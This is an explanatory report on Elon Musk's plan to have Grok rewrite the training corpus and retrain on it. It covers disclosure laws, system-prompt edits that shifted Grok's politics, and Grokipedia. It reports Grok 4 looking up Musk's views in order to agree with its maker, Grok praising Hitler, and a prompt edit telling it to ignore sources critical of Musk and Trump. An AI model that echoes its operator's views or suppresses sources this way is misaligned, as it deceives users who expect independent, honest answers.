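# Musk's plan to retrain Grok on an AI-rewritten corpus of human knowledge

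## What did Musk propose, and what was it meant to fix?

In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI, the artificial intelligence company he founded in 2023, would use its chatbot Grok to rewrite the text that chatbots learn from, then retrain Grok on the new version. He wanted the new version to be free of errors and to include information missing from the original. He announced the plan at the end of a week in which Grok, which answers questions publicly on his social network X, had several times contradicted him or people he sided with.

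### How developers build a chatbot

A corpus is the body of text on which a developer trains a chatbot's language model. Most of it comes from the web. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta, the owner of Facebook, combines publicly available data with licensed data and information from its own products and services. Some developers also add text written by a model, called synthetic data. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Meta used roughly 22 trillion tokens for one version of its Llama 4 model and 40 trillion for another. Meta explains that a token need not be text, and some of these represent pieces of images. If the larger corpus were all English prose, it would contain about 30 trillion words, and a person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need more than 200,000 years to finish it.

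The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so as to raise the probability of the token that really did come next. In mathematical terms it minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole corpus. Truth does not appear anywhere in that formula. Suppose that nine out of ten documents complete a certain sentence with the wrong date. If nothing else in the text tells those documents apart, the model scores best by giving the wrong date a probability of 90% and the right one 10%. (Usually something else does tell them apart, and a model can learn that a certain mistake is typical of a certain kind of page, so the example is a simplification.)

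Pretraining produces a foundation model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into an assistant during post-training, when they show it example answers and reward the responses that human raters or automatic checks prefer. The operator then places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. The prompt doesn't change the model itself, but a few lines can greatly affect its answers. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI told Grok in its system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies. In the findings of its own investigation, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, xAI blamed three lines of instruction, one of which described Grok as "not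 afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

Musk's plan would change the corpus, which comes first in this chain. Changing the corpus is the slowest and most expensive way to intervene, because the developer has to repeat pretraining before the change can have its full effect. The result is also harder for outsiders to notice, because hardly any of them can read a company's corpus, whereas anyone who obtains a system prompt can read it.

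### The posts of June 2025

On 14 June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Democratic state representative in Minnesota, and her husband. Within hours Musk wrote on X that the far left was "murderously violent". A user then asked Grok why this was so, and Grok answered that the evidence did not support the claim.

Three days later another user asked which side had been more violent since 2016. Grok replied that "right-wing political violence has been more frequent and deadly", mentioning the Capitol riot of January 2021 and a mass shooting in El Paso. It added that left-wing violence was rising, reporting could be biased and definitions varied. "Major fail, as this is objectively false," Musk wrote back. "Grok is parroting legacy media." Gizmodo's *Elon Says He’s Working to ‘Fix’ Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) also reports that when someone asked Grok whether it agreed with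 Musk, it largely stood by its answer. It cited 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths, attributing the figures to a study in the journal PNAS and to the think tank CSIS. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) noted that the pattern goes back to at least 2001. On this question the evidence favours Grok's answer over Musk's.

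The second quarrel was about sources. Phillip Buchanan, a conservative personality who posts as catturd2, complained that Grok was lying about him. Grok had linked his account to right-wing extremism, citing Rolling Stone and Media Matters for America, a progressive group that monitors conservative media. Musk told Grok, "Your sourcing is terrible," and added, "You are being updated this week." Al-Sibai, in *You Are Being Updated This Week*, presented the episode as Musk punishing Grok for being accurate. The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk vows to update Grok after chatbot uses Media Matters* took the conservative side, presenting Grok's answer as a smear that Musk had promised to correct. It also printed a fuller version of Grok's reply, which said that training can introduce "unintended slants" and asked for specific examples of lies. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI or Responsible Chatbot?* described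 a similar complaint Musk had made earlier, when Grok checked a post about George Soros and Bill Gates and cited traditional media as trustworthy.

That exchange took place on the night of Friday 20 June, and Musk posted the plan to rewrite the corpus at about the same time. He wrote that xAI would use Grok 3.5 (or perhaps "we should call it 4") "to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and "Then retrain on that." He also gave the reason: "Far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data." Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite*, dates the post to 20 June, while the copy in VOI's *Elon Musk Announces Plans To Use Grok 3.5 To Re-investigate Human Knowledge* is dated 21 June because of the time difference.

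On 21 June Musk asked users of X to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, by which he meant things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Many of the replies were false. Czopek found users asserting that exposure to second-hand smoke is not real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) found Holocaust denial among them. We can't tell from these examples what xAI did with the replies, and a sensible developer would have discarded most of them. But Musk's request included no rule for sorting them, and people who answer a call for politically incorrect facts are very unrepresentative of people who know facts.

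In April 2023, The Independent recalled, Musk told Fox News that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was "training the AI to lie" by using human feedback to keep it from giving the answers its training data supported. He was then blaming post-training, but by June 2025 he blamed the data itself. The change makes some sense because xAI had since built a chatbot that Musk wanted to be different, with its own post-training and system prompts, and it still gave answers he regarded as those of the legacy media.

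Musk had hinted at the new view earlier in the year. In January he talked about synthetic data replacing human-written training data as it ran out, though he warned that synthetic data makes a model more likely to invent things, Fortune (2025) reported. In February, at a summit in Dubai, he said that Grok 3 had learned from a lot of synthetic data, and that it went back and forth through its data to check for logical consistency and removed whatever did not match reality, according to the Tribune. The June posts therefore expanded an idea already circulating at xAI, from removing bad data to rewriting all of it.

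### The procedure Musk described

The posts gave a goal and no method. Musk supplied one in September 2025 at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of a technology podcast, using a Wikipedia page as the example and adding that the same went for books, PDFs and websites. In the transcript by The Singju Post, Grok is to ask of each page "what is true, partially true or false or missing" and then write the page again. With the retraining from the June post added at the end, the steps are these:

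1. Take one document from the existing corpus.
2. Run Grok on it with a large amount of "inference compute", which is computing power that a developer spends on running a finished model, here so that it can reason at length before it writes.
3. Sort the document's statements into true, partly true and false, and list what is missing.
4. Write a new version that drops the falsehoods, corrects the half-truths and supplies the missing context.
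5. Repeat for every other document.
6. Pretrain the next model on the new versions.

One host said he understood that the next training run would not start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages used by many developers. Musk answered as if the work had already begun. A host also suggested publishing the corrected Wikipedia pages, an idea that became Grokipedia, the encyclopedia xAI launched that October.

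Other developers also have models rewrite documents, but usually to rephrase the same content in clearer or more varied words. Musk proposed factual correction, which changes what a document asserts. As he described it, this correction consists of four operations, some of which can be checked much more thoroughly than others. Grok's answer of 17 June illustrates these differences.

Deleting falsehoods is the most straightforward part, because the claim is on the page and a checker can look for evidence against it. Even so, Musk would have deleted the sentence about right-wing violence, which the figures support. Deleting falsehoods would also ruin a lot of useful writing that reports or refutes them, such as a history of a medical fraud, a trial transcript, or a collection of propaganda.

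The plan looks most promising for correcting half-truths. Grok had written that left-wing violence was often less lethal. Its own figures come to 0.34 deaths per incident on the right (91 divided by 267) and 0.29 on the left (19 divided by 66), so the gap in total deaths comes almost entirely from the number of incidents. A model with time to reason could well notice this and improve the answer. The correction would be only as reliable as the counts, which depend on what the people counting classify as political violence.

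Adding context is harder to judge. An editor could add to the same answer that left-wing protests in 2020 damaged property, or that right-wing attacks had been deadlier since 2001. A fact-checker would have no grounds to reject either sentence, but readers would get a different impression depending on which one they saw.

Before adding missing information, Grok would have to decide what is missing, which it can't check against the page itself. Every page leaves out nearly everything, so calling an omission a fault requires a view about what readers ought to know. That view has to come from outside the document, either from the model's earlier training or from xAI's instructions. The call for "divisive facts" makes most sense as an attempt to supply a list of what readers ought to know. Choosing what to add is also where the plan could shift a model's politics the most without introducing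 any false sentences.

### The case for correcting the corpus

The plan has more merit than most early coverage allowed. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing what is common in its corpus, including errors, and post-training is then used to suppress habits the model has already learned. The web contains many mistakes copied from site to site and a growing volume of careless machine-written text. If a model can recognise a mistake when it checks a text carefully, it seems wasteful to train its successor on that mistake and hope that post-training suppresses it.

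Meta, one of xAI's largest competitors, also sees slant as a real problem. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics, and, as 404 Media reported, it attributed this to the training data available on the internet. The evidence is more mixed than Meta's wording suggests. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) pointed out that Llama already gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers to prompts, and the experts it consulted saw an effort to please conservatives. For Wikipedia, Musk's own example, *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025) refers to a 2024 report by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. The report found that articles tended to mention prominent left-leaning American politicians with more positive sentiment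 than right-leaning ones. It called this "suggestive evidence" of bias, which seems about right, since a difference in tone could also reflect a difference in what the politicians did.

Every corpus behind a modern chatbot is to some degree curated pretraining data, meaning that somebody has filtered, reweighted or rewritten it to give the model properties they wanted. OpenAI has employed large numbers of workers, often on low pay, to remove toxic content from training data, as Michigan Public reported. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, on 100 million machine-made examples. A defender of Musk can fairly say that xAI would just be more open about what other developers already do. But Musk's plan would have a model rewrite material such as history books, which neither example involves. Removing a toxic page adds no new claims, and a program can verify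 the solution to a geometry problem.

The failure of simpler methods is another argument for the plan. In February 2025 an xAI employee altered the system prompt so that Grok would ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI withdrew the instruction after users found it, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* recounts. In May a change that xAI called unauthorised made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball. Instructions added after training produce crude and conspicuous effects, so someone who wants a model with a consistent outlook has good reason to change the training data instead.

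### First objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepts much of that reasoning, which is why the plan alarms him. He argues that language models resemble one another politically because their makers train them on more or less the same internet data, and that making one stand out is hard without fine-tuning tricks that probably reduce accuracy. In his account, Musk had finally understood this and so had turned to the data. Marcus headed his post with the Party slogan from George Orwell's *1984* about controlling the past to control the future, and called the plan an attempt to rewrite history to fit Musk's views.

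The comparison to Orwell's novel is loose in one respect. In the novel, the state alters the only archive and destroys the originals, whereas xAI would alter only its own copy. VentureBeat's writer (who in one place misquotes Musk as promising to add "misinformation") was reminded of the burning of the Library of Alexandria, but that comparison is loose for the same reason. Orwell's novel does apply to people who get answers from Grok, because they see neither the source document nor the rewritten one and cannot tell that the two differ.

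VentureBeat's more practical objection was that a biased Grok could harm businesses, even those that don't care about politics. It imagined an investment firm whose Grok-based tool for summarising market news plays down reports of trouble at Musk's own companies, Tesla and SpaceX. Silicon Valley had also mocked Google when its Gemini chatbot drew America's founders as racially diverse, and VentureBeat argued that people who objected to ideology overriding fact in that case should object to Musk's plan too.

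In *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot*, Hadas Gold quoted Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, who thought retraining would make Grok "almost certainly worse" because it would remove a lot of data and add a bias. Frosst runs a competitor and offered no measurements. His argument also assumes that the data Musk removes would mostly be sound, and if it were mostly garbage, the model might improve. Gold also cited a source who said that Musk's advisers had told him Grok "can't just be molded" to his point of view, and that Musk understood this.

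Rumman Chowdhury, who worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her in 2022, was less sure that cost would stop him. She told Axios that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive", but that xAI might still try. Her larger complaint was that, across the industry, a few companies with their own incentives decide such things for everyone, and she suggested treating powerful models more like utilities. Her argument would apply equally to Meta's efforts against left-leaning answers.

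The most direct objection to Musk's procedure follows from his own June post. If every foundation model trained on uncorrected data contains far too much garbage, then so does Grok 3.5, the model he planned to use for the corrections. Extra reasoning time may let a model catch errors it would repeat in a quick reply, but on 17 June Grok had reviewed the evidence about political violence, reconsidered when challenged, and arrived at the answer Musk wanted removed. Left to its own judgement, a rewriting model might therefore keep many of the statements Musk considers errors. If it were instructed to remove them, it would be following his judgement. Marcus wrote in a footnote that the internet is too big to revise by hand and that automating the job to Musk's satisfaction will be hard. He added that training on deliberately altered text may lower a model's scores on benchmarks, the standard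 tests developers use to compare their models, and that Musk might not accept this.

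## Has Grok been retrained this way, and have its answers changed?

Grok's answers have changed a good deal since June 2025, and most of the changes that outsiders could trace came from edits to the system prompt. It is much harder to establish whether xAI has trained any version of Grok on rewritten text. Musk talked in September 2025 as if the work had begun. But the two summaries of training data that xAI has since published under European law don't mention a corrected corpus, and Musk's more recent announcements are about other kinds of data.

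### The models since June 2025

Grok 4 came out within a month of Musk's post. It is very unlikely to have been the retrained model, because Musk planned to use it to rewrite the corpus. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists its training datasets, training methods and data cutoff date as undisclosed. xAI did say that it pretrained the model on mathematics, code and other data, then rewarded it for good step-by-step reasoning. Training took more than ten times the processing power used for the previous version.

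Musk numbers foundation models separately from the products built on them. LatestLY's *Grok Major Improvement Coming* (2025) reports his 14 July 2025 post saying that Grok 4 was V6. He added that V7, then in training, would understand images and video much better. V7 was therefore the first model that could have learned from rewritten text. In another post that month, Musk said he had been unable to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt and that the next foundation model would use more selective data.

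Filtering is a much more modest plan than rewriting. A filter keeps or drops whole documents, so it can't correct one wrong date in a good article. A few weeks after promising to rewrite everything, Musk described the next model as the product of stricter filtering, and in September he again described rewriting. The model numbering has since reached V9, but the company has said most about its data when discussing the products it released in 2026.

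By then xAI belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In July 2026 it took the name SpaceXAI and released Grok 4.5. Axios' *Scoop* reports that SpaceXAI trained the model with Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX was acquiring, and pitched it more for programming and long tasks it carries out by itself than as a chatbot for the public. Musk still called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, but the company's claims were about engineering work, speed and price.

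Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), the company's engineers extended its training with an AI-generated dataset meant to improve reasoning and added "high-quality engineering data". They also used Grok 4.5 to improve the stage of post-training in which the new model learns from example answers, focusing on science and programming. Part of Musk's idea is therefore in use, since one version of Grok helps to prepare what the next one learns from. But developers can often check results in science and programming, as with AlphaGeometry's problems, and can't do the same for an account of the Minnesota shooting or a profile of George Soros.

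Musk has been most enthusiastic about SpaceX's records. In July 2026, according to BASENOR's *Musk*, a post on a vendor's blog, he planned to add engineering data from SpaceX to an upcoming model with two trillion parameters (another word for weights). The data would exclude anything covered by American arms-export rules and would enter in "supplemental training", after pretraining on a broad corpus. On 4 August he told investors that everything SpaceX had produced in 25 years was meant to go into Grok 5, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. That is hard to reconcile with the export rules, and he may have been speaking loosely.

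A week later SpaceX posted a recording of a staff meeting at which Musk went further. "In a way, it will be trained on you," he told employees, adding that the model would inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs (Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*, 2026). He also wanted them to think of themselves as Grok's parents (Hong, *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*, 2026). SpaceX has not specified which messages, logs or records it will use. Of everything Musk announced in 2026, this comes closest to the June 2025 plan, because he again expects the training text to give the model its outlook. But he would now add text by people whose judgement he trusts, without anyone having to correct the rest of the internet. It is unclear how much of a worldview a model could pick up from engineering records, since most of them presumably cover technical details.

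Grok 5 is late. Musk had planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026, but in early December 新智元 found several versions of Grok 4.8 still in beta testing. On 10 November a user asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's rival model, Claude Opus 5.5. He answered that it couldn't, but that Grok 5 should, perhaps in two or three months. 新智元 identifies two big changes in how the company has developed Grok over the past year. One is the SpaceX data, and the other is a six-to-eight-month rewrite of the software used to train and run the models, not of the training data.

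### What disclosure laws have brought out

Outsiders depend on what xAI chooses or is obliged to reveal about the corpus, and it revealed very little by choice. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on openness, marks even the name of xAI's web crawler, the program that collects pages, as not disclosed. The report also gives no point for xAI's account of which of its products supply user data for training.

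California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022 to publish a summary of their training data covering 12 topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the topics, which include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them. Two of the topics are relevant to Musk's plan. A developer must state whether and why it cleaned or processed the data, and whether it used synthetic data. If Grok had rewritten the corpus, an honest summary would have to mention it under both.

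xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. In the complaint it called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. One day later it published a short disclosure anyway, which it described as too general to reveal any secrets, according to PPC Land (2026). Popular AI found that it names only broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material.

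The company made that disclosure in the same document as its safety policy, where it also describes how it tries to make Grok truthful (xAI, 2025). It trains its models to be honest and instructs them through the system prompt not to deceive users. It allows the release of a model that lies in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts what it otherwise states when put under pressure. That is a low standard for a developer whose founder promises maximal truth-seeking. The part of the policy closest to Musk's plan is xAI's statement that it "is exploring" tools to help users sort through inaccurate or biased materials, but xAI doesn't connect these tools with its own training data.

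In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI asked the court to suspend the law during the case. It argued that a model is only as good as its data, that developers spend heavily on finding good data "from sources their competitors are not using", and that a public summary would show rivals where to look. It added that consumers care how a model performs and have little use for technical details about datasets. It also said the law took property without compensation, compelled speech and was too vague to follow.

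Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request in March 2026. According to Reuters' *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law* (2026), he found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win. PPC Land reports that he found xAI's trade secret argument abstract and hypothetical. xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they differed much in size from those of competitors, or that its methods of cleaning data were distinctive.

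A corpus that a frontier model had corrected line by line would be among the most distinctive datasets in the industry, and little else would have helped xAI more in that argument. Its absence from the pleadings is some, but not strong, evidence that no such corpus existed in early 2026. Lawyers who want to protect a secret are reluctant to describe it in a public filing, but Musk had already announced this one on X, and courts can seal sensitive details.

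Bernal treated the required summaries as commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely than other speech, but he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech grounds. On 18 November 2026, the company asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn his refusal. Judge Danielle Forrest pressed California's lawyer on the limits of the state's power to demand information. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in effect.

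California defends the law partly by arguing that data summaries help people judge where a model's biases might come from. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, makes a similar argument in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are already working to comply. Musk's plan supports their argument, since a user of Grok would surely want to know whether the company had edited the history books it was trained on. But a high-level summary might not tell them. "We used synthetic data and processed our datasets for quality" would be true both of a developer that rewrote every page about American politics and of one that generated algebra exercises and deleted duplicates.

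The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to fill in a standard form about their training content. The first one for Grok, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), is dated 8 July. xAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, mainly from public internet sources, along with licensed material, private datasets from third parties, user data and synthetic data. The summary names the crawler that Stanford's assessors had asked about (the "xAI Web Crawler") and says it collected pages from January 2024 to June 2026. It describes the corpus as "intentionally broad", which sounds like an ordinary web corpus and not much like the selective one Musk had promised a year before.

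The July form says only that Grok and other internal models generate synthetic data for "targeted training objectives", which could cover almost anything. A second version, filed five weeks later to cover Grok 4.6, is more specific. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists Grok 4.3 among the models that write training data. These models add material in subjects, languages, tasks and formats where specialised data is scarce, and produce examples for following instructions, reasoning, coding, safety and similar areas. Correcting an encyclopedia article or a history book doesn't fit that description well, because such texts are plentiful and the aim would be to replace them. But the company doesn't claim that the list is complete, so the wording doesn't rule out such corrections.

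The second form also shows that the company made Grok 4.6 from a saved copy of Grok 4.5, without repeating pretraining. It gave the copy further post-training and fine-tuning, with data that included anonymised records of how people work in Cursor. The two models therefore share the same pretraining corpus, and any difference between their political answers must have another cause.

Developers fill in these forms themselves and nobody audits them, as Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. The largest size category has no upper bound, so Grok 4.5 shares it with an open model of only three billion parameters. xAI, OpenAI and Meta all answered yes to all six questions about types of source. Readers can't tell from the form whether a developer corrects its corpus unless the developer volunteers that information.

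The company has confirmed that Grok models write some of the text on which later Groks train. Musk has announced and described a plan to rewrite the whole corpus and retrain on it. The company has not disclosed what share of the training tokens is synthetic, whether the synthetic text includes Grokipedia articles, or whether pretraining used corrected versions of any web pages. It may well have run small trials. A completed rewrite seems unlikely, mostly because Musk tends to talk publicly about this kind of work. He has disclosed the size of unreleased models, the programming languages of his training software and the use of his employees' work, so it would be strange for him to finish his most ambitious data project without announcing it.

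### How Grok's answers moved

xAI has usually changed what Grok says by editing its system prompt. The February 2025 instruction protecting Musk and Trump and the May instruction about South Africa showed how imprecise this method is. Grok brought up South Africa in replies about baseball because the system prompt is included in every conversation, whatever the topic, and the model has to determine whether each instruction applies.

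In early July, xAI gave Grok a more broadly worded prompt that told it to assume some information from the media is biased. The prompt also included the lines about political incorrectness that preceded the posts praising Hitler. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The instruction applied Musk's June complaint about the legacy media when Grok answered questions.

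Another of Grok's answers changed even faster. When a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix the answer by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns, according to WBUR (2025).

The New York Times measured how Grok's answers had shifted overall in an analysis published in September 2025. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, the interface that lets programs use the model directly. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that they recreated earlier versions of the chatbot by attaching the system prompts xAI had used at different times. With the prompt of 16 May, The Decoder notes, Grok avoided answering whether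 the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok's answers depend a lot on the setting, since a month later the public version on X gave the clear answer that annoyed Musk.

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to the newspaper passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. Answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

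If the split was 21 to 14 and each direction was equally likely, the right would have come out at least that far ahead about 16% of the time by chance, so the count alone is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Two other details strengthen the case. WBUR puts the number of answers in the thousands, so the reporters must have asked each question many times, which removes much of the random variation in any single reply. The changes also follow subject matter, with economics going one way and social issues the other, which wouldn't happen by chance. This suggests that the updates pushed Grok to the right on some subjects and that xAI had poor control over the rest.

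The test compared Grok with its own earlier behaviour, so it shows that Grok changed but not where it stood relative to other chatbots. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later adjustments brought Grok back closer to neutrality.

In November 2025, Anthropic compared models in a different way. It gave each one pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as arguing for and against a policy, and had a Claude model grade whether both replies were equally helpful. Grok 4 scored near the top, close to Google's Gemini and Anthropic's own models. This doesn't contradict the New York Times, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both sides and still reliably give right-leaning answers when asked what it thinks about taxes. Anthropic has a competing product, but it is hard to see how that would have favoured Grok.

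When a user asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before replying, which no one at xAI claims to have intended. In the company's explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that it was made by xAI, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to agree with the company. Grok 4 has no surname, and when users asked for one, it also ran a search, found a viral joke about the Hitler episode, and called itself "MechaHitler".

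xAI dealt with both problems in the system prompt. It told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". On questions about Grok's own identity, it added that outside sources "cannot be trusted" and that the model should avoid searching. It posted the changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company has thus been fairly open about its prompts, but has gone to court over its data.

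### Why a changed answer says little about the corpus

It is tempting to take a rightward shift in Grok as a sign that Musk's plan is working. The difficulty is that an answer depends on several things at once. In the notation of probability, Grok's reply is a draw from

p(answer | question, system prompt, search results; θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights. The weights in turn depend on the corpus used in pretraining and on everything done in post-training. A change in any of these can change the answer. To attribute a shift to the corpus, a tester would have to hold the rest constant.

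The New York Times did nearly the reverse, varying the system prompt. Where the model behind the API stayed the same, its weights were identical, so the corpus can't have caused the difference. The result is good evidence that prompts are enough to shift Grok's politics. It isn't evidence about V7 or any later foundation model, and the test was ten months old when Grok 4.5 came out.

In other cases, Grok's answers changed too quickly for the rewritten corpus to be the cause. Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months, so when an answer changes overnight after Musk complains, or over a holiday weekend, xAI must have changed something else. If Grok looks up Musk's posts before giving an opinion, a new post can change its answer within minutes, without xAI changing anything.

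A comparison between Grok 4 and Grok 4.5 would be harder to interpret, because the foundation model may differ, but the company would also have changed the post-training. Similar answers wouldn't rule out retraining on a rewritten corpus either. A Grok trained on a thoroughly rewritten corpus might sound just like the old one if post-training and the system prompt steered it towards careful neutrality on every political question.

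A convincing test would start with the foundation models before post-training, with no system prompt and no access to search. The tester could take an unfinished sentence on a disputed question, such as which side has committed more political violence, and compare the probabilities that the older and newer models assign to each ending. Even a clear difference might only mean that the newer corpus included more posts from X.

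Grok's answers about minor facts would be better evidence of retraining on a rewritten corpus than its answers about politics. Models trained on the web tend to repeat its wrong dates and misattributed quotations. If Grok had removed those errors from its successor's training text, the successor should give the correct facts from memory while other companies' models still repeated the errors. Post-training would be an unlikely explanation, since hardly anyone would teach a chatbot thousands of corrections to obscure trivia. The test would work through the ordinary API, provided the tester could be sure Grok was not searching the web.

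## How is Grokipedia written, and who can correct it?

Outsiders can't read xAI's training corpus, but they can read Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes largely by reworking Wikipedia. The process is fairly close to the one Musk described, except that it produces a public website instead of a new model. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok accepts or rejects them, and it stopped doing either for about five months in 2026.

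### Origin and launch

At the All-In Summit in September 2025, Musk explained how Grok would correct a Wikipedia page. David Sacks, one of the hosts and the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, suggested publishing the results as "Grokipedia". "Wikipedia is so biased, it's a constant war," he said. Musk had praised Wikipedia on its 20th anniversary in 2021, but by December 2024 he was calling it "Wokepedia" and urging people to stop donating to it.

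Musk announced Grokipedia on X on 30 September 2025, calling it a necessary step towards xAI's goal of "understanding the Universe". Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* reports that he then delayed the launch "to do more work to purge out the propaganda". Grok's first drafts evidently contained material he objected to, so someone at xAI had to direct the rewriting.

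Grokipedia launched on 27 October 2025 as version 0.1. The next day, Fortune counted 885,279 articles, compared with more than 7 million on the English Wikipedia.

Readers soon noticed that many of the articles were nearly the same as Wikipedia's. On 31 October Musk said that this was intentional. Adair (2026) recalls in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Musk's programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Starting with the most popular articles makes sense for a product because people look those up, but it is a less obvious way to correct errors, since Wikipedia's volunteers have usually checked those articles the most.

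According to DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (2026), the site had over 6 million articles by August 2026. At least 5 million of them therefore can't have come from the list Musk mentioned, and his explanation doesn't cover how Grok wrote those.

### Copied, altered and new articles

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy and change its text, provided they credit it and share the result on the same terms. A separate encyclopedia that starts from such a copy is called a fork. Prospect compares Grokipedia with Ruwiki, a pro-Russian fork, and points out that Grok, like virtually all large language models, relies heavily on Wikipedia for training data.

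Some Grokipedia articles are almost verbatim copies of Wikipedia's and carry a notice that the content is "adapted from Wikipedia". At launch these included the entries on Lamborghini and the PlayStation 5. In other articles Grok kept most of Wikipedia's text and changed a few details. The entry on the Canadian singer Feist, for example, matched Wikipedia's except for an added sentence about her father's death in 2021, which cited an article from 2017. Grok wrote a third group from scratch, and xAI publishes those under its own licence.

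The notices don't reliably show how much Grok changed. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared Grokipedia with a full copy of Wikipedia and found that much of the content is highly derivative, even in articles without the Wikipedia licence. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that more than half of the entries largely follow Wikipedia. Grok significantly rewrote a smaller share, often on more sensitive topics. A site-wide average will therefore overstate how closely Grokipedia matches Wikipedia on the subjects Musk complained about.

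When Grok adds material, it seems to draw on whatever it can find on the open web. Tech Policy Press' *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, by the internet researcher Ryan McGrady, describes commercial sites, apparent content farms and personal blogs appearing alongside traditional news outlets. McGrady found that "emotional bias", labels such as "pseudoscience" and a failure to present alternative perspectives all count against a source. Counting the label "pseudoscience" against a source changes what Grok writes about homeopathy before it has examined any evidence. Grok may also have a rule against citing Wikipedia. Jason Koebler of 404 Media found pages containing stray text such as "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", apparently left over from Grok's reasoning.

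### How a correction is made

Nobody outside the company can edit a Grokipedia article directly. Since version 0.2, released on 21 November 2025, a correction has gone through these steps:

1. A registered reader highlights a passage, clicks "Suggest Edit" and fills in a form summarising the change. The reader can also supply new wording and sources.
2. The suggestion joins a queue, marked "in review". Grok evaluates it, explains its decision, and marks it "approved" or "rejected".
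3. If Grok approves the suggestion, it changes the article itself and marks the suggestion "implemented".
4. Grok also submits suggestions of its own, then reviews them in the same way.

The Cornell Review's *Musk Launches Grokipedia, an AI-written Encyclopedia* reports submitting two corrections and one suggestion about Cornell University to Grokipedia, and Grok updated the page within seven minutes. On Wikipedia, most edits appear at once without approval, but other volunteers can reverse them just as quickly, and a disputed change may take weeks of argument.

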